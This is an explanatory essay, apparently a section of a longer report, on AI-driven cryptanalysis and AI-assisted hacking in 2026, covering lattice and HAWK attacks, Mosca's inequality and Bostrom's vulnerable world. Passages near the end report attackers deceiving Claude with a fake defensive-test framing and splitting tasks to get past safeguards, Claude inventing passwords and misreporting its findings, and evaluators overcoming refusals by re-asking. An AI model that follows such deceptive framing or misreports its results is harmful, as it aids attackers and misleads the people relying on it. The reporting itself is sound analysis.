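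Human experts make similar errors, and AI can help to find them. In June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey et al., 2026) proposed an attack far more serious than Anthropic's. The computation it required would grow only polynomially with key size, so larger keys could not have saved the scheme. The attack relied on four unproven assumptions, which the researchers acknowledged they had not tested by experiment. Saarinen tried to build it with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over two days. A crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts at a toy size of n = 8, and in none of 51 attempts at n = 16.

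Those 51 failures prove little by themselves, since at the earlier success rate we would expect less than one success in that many attempts. The better evidence was that a quantity determining how often the step should succeed rose from about 242 to about 87,000 when n doubled, far too fast for a polynomial attack. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption. Cong Ling, who co-developed the attack, later accepted that the assumption was invalid and wrote that AI had outpaced his group twice, once in finding the error and once in attacking HAWK.

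Cryptographers are looking for ways to cope with the number of claims. Apon has called for a common standard for judging AI-generated attacks. Saarinen expects conferences to start requiring proofs that a computer can check, partly because some papers already have 50 pages of proofs that reviewers are not obliged to read. Green warns that such a proof is only as good as the statement it proves, and that often only an expert can tell whether that statement is the right one.

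These delays mostly affect attacks that require too much computation to run. A criminal who wanted to forge a software update would not need a reviewer or a formal proof, because a device accepting the forgery would confirm that the attack worked.

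## Is the cryptography in daily use at risk, and what would a break allow?

Press coverage often conflated two more disclosures about AI and cryptography. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the grids of points behind the newest post-quantum standards. Anyone can read them, and the attack they describe is far too slow to use. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on. Nobody has published those weaknesses, so outsiders can't judge how serious they are.

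### A faster attack that is still too slow

Lattice cryptography already protects much of the web. About 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, NIST's lattice standard for agreeing on keys (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Browsers typically pair ML-KEM with an older algorithm, so an attacker would have to break both. ML-DSA is the corresponding standard for signatures.

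Both standards depend on a problem called learning with errors. Suppose someone picks a few secret whole numbers and publishes a list of equations in them, such as 7a + 3b + 5c ≈ 4. The arithmetic wraps around at some fixed number, as a clock does at twelve, and each answer is off by a small random amount. Without the errors, school algebra would recover a, b and c. The errors rule that out, and with several hundred secret numbers instead of three, the best methods for ordinary computers take exponential time.

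Hundreds of unrelated equations take up a lot of space, so ML-KEM and ML-DSA arrange the numbers in blocks, in which one row of 256 numbers determines all the other rows. Cryptographers call the result a structured lattice. The smallest ML-KEM public key is 800 bytes long, compared with 9,616 bytes for FrodoKEM, a similar scheme without the structure. But an attacker can also try to exploit the regular pattern.

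An internal research version of Claude found a way to exploit that pattern with a quantum computer. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but far more slowly than 2^n. A typical example is n^(log n), with the logarithm in base 2. At n = 1024, n^(log n) is 1024^10, or 2^100, while 2^n is 2^1024. If a defender doubles n to 2048, an attack that takes n^(log n) steps needs 2^121, about two million times as many as before, while an attack that takes 2^n steps needs 2^1024 times as many.

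These formulas leave out a multiplier in the exponent, which is large in this attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where n is the size of a block, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is the multiplier, which grows like a power of k. ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix n at 256. Without the multiplier, the attack would need 256^8, or 2^64, operations, which would be alarming. But the group estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards, on assumptions that favour the attacker. Ignoring smaller factors, the multiplier must therefore be well above 15.

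The stronger versions of the standards add blocks and keep the block size at 256, so ML-KEM-512 has two blocks and ML-KEM-1024 has four. The number of blocks, k, is in the exponent of the new attack's running time, so adding blocks makes the attack much slower. Anthropic's result does show that if designers instead kept the number of blocks fixed and made each one larger, security against quantum computers would rise far more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

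Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it outperforms the alternatives only on problems too large for anyone to solve, and the review group applies the word to this attack. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) says the attack would need 2^1000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Martin points out that 2^1000 would exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe even if every atom contained a universe of its own. The review group's figure counts operations instead, and a machine with few qubits can perform many operations, but neither quantity is close to achievable.

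The new attack is slower than the ones cryptographers already had. NIST intended ML-KEM-512 to be about as hard to break as AES-128, whose keys take 2^128 operations to search. Anyone with a large quantum computer would do far better to attack RSA, because the work in Shor's method grows roughly with the cube of the key length. A 2,048-bit key would take about 2^33 basic steps, not counting the considerable extra work of correcting the machine's errors. The group therefore advised organisations to continue moving to the lattice standards.

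### How much confidence the result deserves

The Cryptography Incident Review Group is a panel of 21 researchers from institutions including MIT and Stanford, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Anthropic gave several of them its results on 16 November, two weeks before publication. It told them it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice schemes with ordinary computers, or unstructured lattices with quantum computers. The other three papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, which the group considers meaningful evidence for the security of these lattices. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, also concluded that the results do not break lattice cryptography.

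Researchers disagree more about what comes next. The group thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, but leaves open whether they will ever threaten the standards. For the attack just to match a 2^128 search at n = 256, the multiplier in the exponent would have to fall from well above 15 to about 2. The Block reported that Justin Drake, a researcher on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, told readers not to count on that gap, writing that "history points to large constants melting". Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still ranked ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

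The MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more". Scott Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, was more worried, because AI is producing mathematical discoveries so quickly. He called this "a period of enormous volatility for cryptography". Vaikuntanathan was assessing the attack as it stands, whereas Aaronson was considering how long any such assessment will stay true.

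As of 1 December, no human mathematician had independently checked the proofs. Anthropic had written versions of them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but only AI models had compared those formal statements with the claims in the papers. The review group also used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate its cost. No one can run the attack, unlike the one on HAWK. Ryan told the Wall Street Journal that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist yet, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

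An error in the proofs would probably be good news for people using the standards today, since the attack would fail. It would be more worrying if the reviewers missed a better way to run the attack and it needs fewer resources than estimated. They had two weeks, and they called their assessment an initial one.

In a footnote, the group distinguishes Anthropic's result from recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. It writes that those attacks use "OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis", a claim that could turn out to be more important than the papers.

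The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle in which the solver has n switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches, and must find a setting that satisfies every condition. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. Faster methods exist, but their exponents still grow in proportion to n, and the hypothesis is that this must be true of every method. Computer scientists have used it since around 2000 to argue that many other problems are hard. A refutation would be among the most important results in the field for decades, but it would not necessarily break any cipher. For example, a method taking 2^(n/log n) steps would refute the hypothesis but still need about 2^50,000 steps for a million switches.

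The footnote is weak evidence for such a large claim. The group gives no reference for the refutation and no figures for the attacks based on it, and Martin, NPR and The Block all covered the lattice papers without mentioning the refutation. The group's members are well placed to know about such a result, so the claim deserves attention, but it won't be established until specialists can examine a published proof.

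### The weaknesses nobody has published

Two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies wrote in a joint statement that AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". Some reports tied this to Anthropic's papers. For example, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's advice as following from them. But a US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

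In a joint statement dated 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that each company, working separately, had discovered flaws in certain algorithms that keep internet traffic secure while its researchers were testing unreleased models. Because these are mathematical weaknesses, no software patch can remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

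Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already supported part of this account. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). However, his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so his confirmation is not fully independent.

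Neither the companies nor the governments have named the algorithms or explained how much weaker they have become. Whitehouse would not say whether an attack needs a quantum computer. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they did not make clear whether both had found the same weakness. If two laboratories found the same flaw independently within months, a third could probably find it too.

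The companies present moving to post-quantum cryptography as the remedy. That move replaces public-key algorithms such as RSA and elliptic curves but leaves AES in place, so the weaknesses are probably in public-key algorithms. The NSA also told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several methods it does not approve, including some that websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies use widely. For systems that can't yet change, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). This is only weak evidence that shorter keys are the problem, because the agency did not say that anyone had weakened these algorithms and had preferred RSA keys of that length for years.

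The agencies said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", which, read literally, leaves room for a threat that is immediate but narrow. Whitehouse went further and said that there was no immediate threat. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security", and he told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

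Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Companies seldom hurry such expensive work without a reason, though part of the reason may be to protect their reputations. The British agency, by contrast, kept its existing target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Together, these decisions suggest that the weakness is real and could grow, but that none of the three organisations expects criminals to exploit it within months.

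### A scare over the wrong discovery

Public alarm started before either disclosure. Rumours circulated for two weeks in November, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. On Friday 27 November Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming but that it would not endanger deployed systems. That Sunday Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who co-wrote the HAWK paper, posted a link to the review group's new website, and readers took it as a sign that something serious had happened. Weis then explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he was not announcing anything. The papers appeared the next evening.

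The Tech Portal reports that experts told CNN the lack of information had caused needless panic online and in boardrooms. Before publication, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, publicly reassured owners of Bitcoin and Ethereum. Afterwards he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to "random folks like me". Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, called the affair a "nothingburger".

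There is a good case for the two weeks of private review, because the papers arrived with an expert assessment that most readers could not have made themselves. But a short public notice that no deployed system was at risk would have given attackers nothing useful. On 1 December NPR reported that fears of a hidden discovery had proved unfounded. A day later the US government confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography in use, though nothing like the collapse people had feared. The timing made matters worse, because anyone who had just learned to dismiss the first story had reason to dismiss the second, which concerned systems they were using.

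### What a practical break would allow

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers first use a public-key algorithm to agree on a secret key, then encrypt everything else with a symmetric cipher such as AES. An attacker who breaks the first step learns the key and doesn't need to attack AES. Browsers and servers now usually agree on a new key for each connection, so the attacker must repeat the work each time. If a break took a day on a large cluster, the cluster could open only 365 connections a year, so its owner would have to choose them carefully. If a break took a second, the cluster could open more than 31 million.

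A break in a signature algorithm would let an attacker impersonate people, companies and machines. Websites prove their identity with certificates, short files that a trusted authority has signed. Someone who could forge that signature could set up a fake bank website that a browser would accept as real, or distribute malicious software as a genuine update.

Attackers have already done the second of these. In May 2012 security researchers announced the discovery of Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in Iran and other parts of the Middle East. An infected machine posed as a Microsoft update server to other computers on its network. Those computers installed Flame because it carried what looked like a valid Microsoft signature.

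The attackers obtained that signature through MD5, the hash function that cryptographers had broken in 2004. One Microsoft licensing service for business customers still used MD5 to sign certificates. The attackers prepared a harmless certificate, which the service signed automatically, and a second certificate with the same MD5 fingerprint that allowed its holder to sign Windows software. A signature covers only the fingerprint, so they could copy the signature from the first certificate to the second. They also had to predict details that the service would add, including a serial number that depended on the exact millisecond of the request.

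The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens examined the forged certificate and found traces of an unpublished collision attack. Whoever built Flame, which press reports attributed to the United States and Israel, had therefore advanced the mathematics in secret. Few organisations in 2012 employed anyone who could have devised such an attack. Microsoft blocked the certificates within a week of the announcement, but by then Flame had been spreading for at least two years. Researchers had publicly broken MD5 eight years earlier, but one forgotten service still relied on it, which made the forgery possible.

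Digital assets are the most direct target. The owner of a bitcoin controls it by signing transactions with a private key. Anyone who could work out that key from the public one could transfer the money, and no bank could reverse the payment. Some coins would be easier to steal because their full public keys have been visible for years, whereas many Bitcoin addresses show only a hash of the key until the owner first spends from them. Bitcoin and Ethereum use elliptic-curve signatures, so the lattice papers do not affect them, but a serious weakness in elliptic curves would. Drake said that the Ethereum Foundation had already brought its target date for resisting both quantum computers and AI forward to mid-2028.

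Different attackers would benefit from different breaks. Decrypting old traffic is mainly useful to an organisation that has recorded it, usually a state. Forging signatures or stealing cryptocurrency would be as useful to a criminal gang, or to an AI agent seeking access or money without authorisation, as to a state.

### Recorded traffic and Mosca's inequality

A forged signature works only while devices still accept the algorithm behind it, but recorded encrypted data can be decrypted whenever a break is found. Intelligence agencies collect data they cannot yet read in the hope of decrypting it later, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information". In 2023 the NSA had already identified information that must stay secret for a long time as especially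 exposed.

The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years data must stay secret, y the number of years an organisation needs to replace its cryptography, and z the number of years until someone can break the old algorithm. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data will become readable too soon, because the organisation continues to send vulnerable messages until year y, and the last of them must stay secret until year x + y.

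The table applies this to four invented cases, first assuming an attack arrives in 15 years, then in 6. The last two columns give the longest time for which an attacker could read a message that should still be secret.

| Data | Secrecy needed (x) | Time to migrate (y) | x + y | Attack in 15 years | Attack in 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for a company merger | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | None | None |
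| Payment card number | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years | None | 2 years |
| Medical record | 25 years | 5 years | 30 years | 15 years | 24 years |
| Military plans on old equipment | 25 years | 20 years | 45 years | 25 years | 25 years |

The migration time in the last row is realistic. The NSA has said that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

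For the medical record, the time it must stay secret (x) is by itself longer than the time until the cryptography can be broken (z). Even if the hospital replaced its cryptography tonight, an attacker who had captured yesterday's traffic could read the record in 15 years, when it should stay secret for another 10. Faster migration protects only messages sent after the cryptography is replaced.

Most signatures don't have to stay secure for decades, so x is close to zero and the organisation only has to migrate before the attack arrives. But a car or satellite may check the first program it runs with a permanent key that the manufacturer can't replace after the sale. For such a device, y is the rest of its working life. MeriTalk reports that the NSA told operators to give priority to these built-in checks for this reason.

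The least certain number in the sum is z, and AI makes it harder to estimate. Outsiders can partly follow the progress of quantum computers, because companies publish the size and error rates of their machines. A mathematical discovery may come without such warning, and if it works on ordinary computers, its finder can use it the same day. The finder may also keep it secret, as the makers of Flame did. Organisations that based their schedules on the expected arrival of quantum computers therefore did not plan for a mathematical discovery, which could also shrink z suddenly.

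### Attackers usually go around cryptography

Even if worry about cryptography is well founded, the greater risk may lie in the software, networks and people around it. Schneier's *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, from June 2026, a month before Anthropic announced its attacks on HAWK and AES, repeated an argument he had been making since 2000. He argued that mathematics favours the defender, because adding one bit to a key takes the defender almost no extra work and doubles the attacker's. Defenders have no such advantage with software, networks and people, so a sensible attacker steals a password, exploits a programming error or tricks an employee instead. Schneier wrote that AI "isn't advancing cryptography" but is changing computer security, because it is good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them.

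The first half of that claim looked wrong within weeks, but the main argument did not depend on it. IBM attributes most data breaches to human error, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. A gang that wants hospital records this year will almost certainly break into a server instead of attacking the encryption. For ordinary crime, AI that finds software flaws is the more pressing danger, and the secret weaknesses that the NSA announced make little difference.

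The argument is weaker where an attacker has no way around the cryptography. One example is an encrypted conversation that someone recorded ten years ago. Both computers deleted the key when the conversation ended, and the participants may have thrown the machines away. If they kept no copy of what they said, an attacker can read the recording only by breaking the mathematics behind the encryption. Cryptocurrency keys are similar. An owner may keep the private key on a device that never goes online, but a thief who could calculate it from the public key would not need the device.

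The defender's mathematical advantage can also disappear. Schneier's point about the extra bit assumes the best attack takes exponential time. Longer keys would give little protection against a polynomial-time attack, like the one researchers mistakenly claimed against HAWK in June.

Attackers who could bypass cryptography sometimes have reason to break it instead. Breaking into computers one at a time is slow, and each attempt may alert the victim. A forged signature let Flame's operators infect machines that had every current security update. Manufacturers also rely on signed updates to repair other flaws. They could patch even a hundred flaws that AI found in a phone's software, but if AI found a way to forge the manufacturer's signature, the phone could not distinguish a patch from an attack.

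## Why might human misuse be the greater threat?

Misuse may be the greater threat because many people already want to do harm. Criminals extort hospitals and steal cryptocurrency, and intelligence agencies read each other's messages. Most of them have lacked the skill for a mathematical attack like the one behind Flame. If an AI system supplies that skill to whoever asks, many more people can act on intentions they already have. This argument doesn't depend on the system having harmful goals of its own, because a system that does exactly what its user wants is dangerous when the user wants to do harm.

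Some people clearly want to do harm, so the argument depends on whether a lack of skill has been stopping them and whether AI makes up for it.

There is strong evidence that AI makes ordinary hacking easier. When a company releases a security patch, an attacker can compare the old and new code, find the flaw that the patch repairs, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. This used to require an expert in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its finished code. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built eight working exploits by itself. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

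Freely available models can do some of this too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the freely downloadable GLM-5.3 produced exploits for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, describes the general effect as turning rare expertise into a commodity.

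Cryptanalysis is harder than developing an exploit from a software patch, because no patch shows the attacker where the weakness is. But a computer scientist who was not a lattice expert guided the attack on HAWK, so cryptanalysis already requires less skill than it used to.

### The many-actors calculation

Suppose each person with access to a dangerous capability has a small probability p of trying to cause serious harm with it in a given year. The probability that one person does not try is 1 − p. If N people decide independently, the probability that none of them tries is (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one attempt is therefore:

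1 − (1 − p)^N

Let p be 1 in 100,000, a figure invented for the example. With 10,000 people, (1 − p)^N is about 0.905, so the chance of at least one attempt each year is about 9.5 per cent. With a million people, an attempt is almost certain. The last column of the table assumes that one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

| People with access (N) | Expected attempts a year | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of at least one success |
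|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

The chance of a successful attack is much lower than the chance of an attempt. If a million people have access, ten attempts are expected each year, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the chance of a success in a given year is still below 10 per cent. But AI can change the success rate as well as the number of people with access. If better models raised the rate to one in ten, the effect would be about the same as giving ten times as many people access.

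Independence means that one person's decision doesn't affect another's and that no outside event influences many people at once. Real attackers work in groups, copy each other and react to the same wars. If their decisions are linked but each person's probability stays at p, attempts cluster and more years pass without any. In the extreme case, where all 10,000 people act together or not at all, the yearly chance of an attempt is just p, or 1 in 100,000. But a widely reported attack can inspire imitators, which raises p.

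The formula also uses the same p for every user. A company's first 10,000 users may be researchers whose identities it has checked, while the next million may include anyone with an internet connection. Wider access would then increase the average p along with N, and the table would understate the difference.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to technology in general. He imagined that physicists had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but among billions there would be hundreds who did, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would help to destroy civilisation even if it did them great harm.

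Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society changes in fundamental ways. Three conditions would have to change: policing cannot reliably stop small groups, global governance is weak, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

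Bostrom also explains how ease of use trades off against destructiveness. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that killed billions, civilisation would probably not last long, because only one group would have to succeed.

Forged software updates are closer to the small bomb. The faulty CrowdStrike update cost more than $5 billion, and the world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so halving global output would take roughly 10,000 incidents of that size in a year. A deliberate attack could do much more damage than an accident, and one broken algorithm would expose many products at once. Even so, a cryptographic break would be unlikely to meet Bostrom's definition unless it led to something worse, such as a war.

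Critics object that very few people want unlimited destruction, which is a good reason to doubt the most extreme scenarios. But an attacker who can break cryptography needs only an ordinary motive such as greed, and people are much more likely to attempt theft than mass murder. Greed also limits the damage, because a thief who destroyed confidence in bitcoin would be left with worthless coins.

People often claim that guns, germs and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that he had seen no data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also warned against basing policy on unlikely extremes. His objection still matters because recent figures on AI-assisted hacking mostly count attacks rather than measure the damage each attacker does.

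### How soon other attackers could catch up

An organised criminal group could afford to search for an attack. The attacks on HAWK and AES each cost about $100,000 in model use, while the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid one ransomware gang about $4.4 million in 2021. The main risk is that a search might find nothing, since a practical attack on a given algorithm may not exist.

Criminals also need a model that will do the work. Open-weight models suit them because the developer can't monitor or ban users, or withdraw the model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that, on its index of general capability, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months,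 compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI gave the models 70 hacking tasks, some of them in cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from February. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. On tasks that DeepSeek and a comparable closed model both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and the closed model cost $12.50.

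It is unclear whether the gap is still closing. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the unusually large advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

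If a lag of four to seven months did apply to that advance, open-weight models would reach the level of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. All of these estimates are short compared with the five to twenty years organisations may need to replace their cryptography. The lag helps people who can install a patch within a week much more than it helps the owner of a satellite whose key cannot be changed.

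An attacker may not have to wait for an open-weight model. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ перетворює кібератаки на конвеєр*, a news report on findings by Google, describes criminals who steal companies' login details to use their AI accounts for free. Some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day. Underground sellers offer access to leading models, and to models without safeguards, for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Finding the AES attack took about a billion tokens, which would cost $100 to $25,000 at those prices, although the cheapest models probably could not have found it.

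Stealing the description of an attack would be even easier than stealing the model that found it. A leading model fills many large files, while the description may fit in a short document or in one employee's memory, and anyone who obtains it no longer needs the model.

Bostrom describes a related problem faced by the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. To persuade colleagues not to publish, Szilard had to explain what worried him, and every explanation spread the idea further. Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar problem in December 2026. They named no algorithm, but announcing that a weakness existed still gave rivals a reason to keep looking. Even a false report of success revived the AI agents' search for the Keccak attack.

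### What attackers have done with AI so far

The best-documented misuse involves ordinary hacking, and none of the cases below depended on a mathematical attack on cryptography. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have. It rates AI use as confirmed in 146 of them. AI ran 25 attacks on its own and 67 with some human direction, and it assisted people in the other 197. The attacks that AI ran, with or without human direction, made up 13 of the 80 reported in 2025 and 79 of the 177 reported in 2026.

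These figures depend on what investigators notice and publish. Part of the increase may come from greater interest in AI, and many of the attacks might have happened without AI. The figures are better evidence of attackers delegating more work to AI than of a rise in total harm.

The case described in the most detail is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

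According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets and built a system around Claude that divided the operation into small, harmless-looking tasks. They told Claude it was working for a cybersecurity company on a defensive test. Claude then explored the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign.

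Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic's records, and security researchers complained that the company had published no technical traces that others could use to check its account. If the account is accurate, this was clearly misuse, even though Claude did a large share of the work, because people chose the purpose and the victims and deceived the model about what it was doing.

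By late 2026, attackers had automated more of their work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes exploit_agent, a system that Google's researchers found on a server its operators had left exposed. It used several AI models to examine software updates, find flaws, write exploits and launch them without a person directing those stages. The server's contents suggested that the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Someone still had to build the system and give it a purpose, and Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguished such cases from fully autonomous attacks.

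Three other cases from 2026 show how quickly AI-assisted attackers can move, though the published accounts say less about who did what:

- In August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. RBC-Ukraine reports that they used AI to launch a mass attack on hundreds of companies within four days of the flaws becoming public, and took control of whole company networks within minutes.
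- In November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool in which AI agents carry out several stages of a break-in. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the bureau's statement that it lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once.
- In December, Microsoft linked a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, to an intrusion at an internet provider. The attackers reached subscriber records and planted hidden remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

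The FBI's warning is the most direct support for the claim that AI replaces skill. Misuse also extends beyond hacking. *AI in the Crosshairs* (Maier, 2026) summarises an Anthropic report on misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covers propaganda, surveillance, scams, weapons and biology as well as hacking.

These cases also support Schneier's point that criminals have easier routes than cryptography. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. Easier routes make criminals less likely to break cryptography, but they do not make misuse a smaller threat overall, because AI is improving those routes too. Criminals might also use a cryptographic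 attack that someone else had found, even if they would never have paid to search for it.

### Defenders have the same tools

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Over two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. According to Anthropic, those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to more capable models and to better methods of directing them and filtering out false reports.

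Defenders have some advantages, since they can examine their own code before releasing it and remove flaws before attackers can use them. But a fix protects people only after they install it. GLM-5.3 built its $1,000 exploits from Firefox's published fixes, so finding flaws faster helps Mozilla but also gives attackers more fixes to study.

Not everyone can respond as quickly as Mozilla. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who heads the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can help to stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a break-in. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

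In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the best place to stop misuse is usually downstream of the model, where an attacker tries to use its output. A model writing a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a salesperson from a fraudster, but an email filter can examine the sender's address, the link and the attachment. They also expect safeguards inside models to remain easy to evade, and worry that restricting models to a few companies would make society more fragile and deprive defenders of useful tools.

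The first half of their argument applies well to cryptanalysis, because a request for an attack rarely reveals the user's intent. Downstream protection also works against many forgeries. For example, a manufacturer could require a second signature from an unrelated algorithm, or release an update to a few devices first and watch for problems.

Downstream defence works less well when billions of devices already use the weak algorithm, and it cannot protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. It also depends on someone knowing that the algorithm has been broken, and states have more reason than other attackers to keep a break secret.

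### Why states are a separate case

A state could gain more from an unannounced break than any criminal could. It may already hold years of recorded traffic, and it can wait years to benefit. Once its targets learn of the weakness, they will start changing their algorithms, so its best strategy is to use the break secretly.

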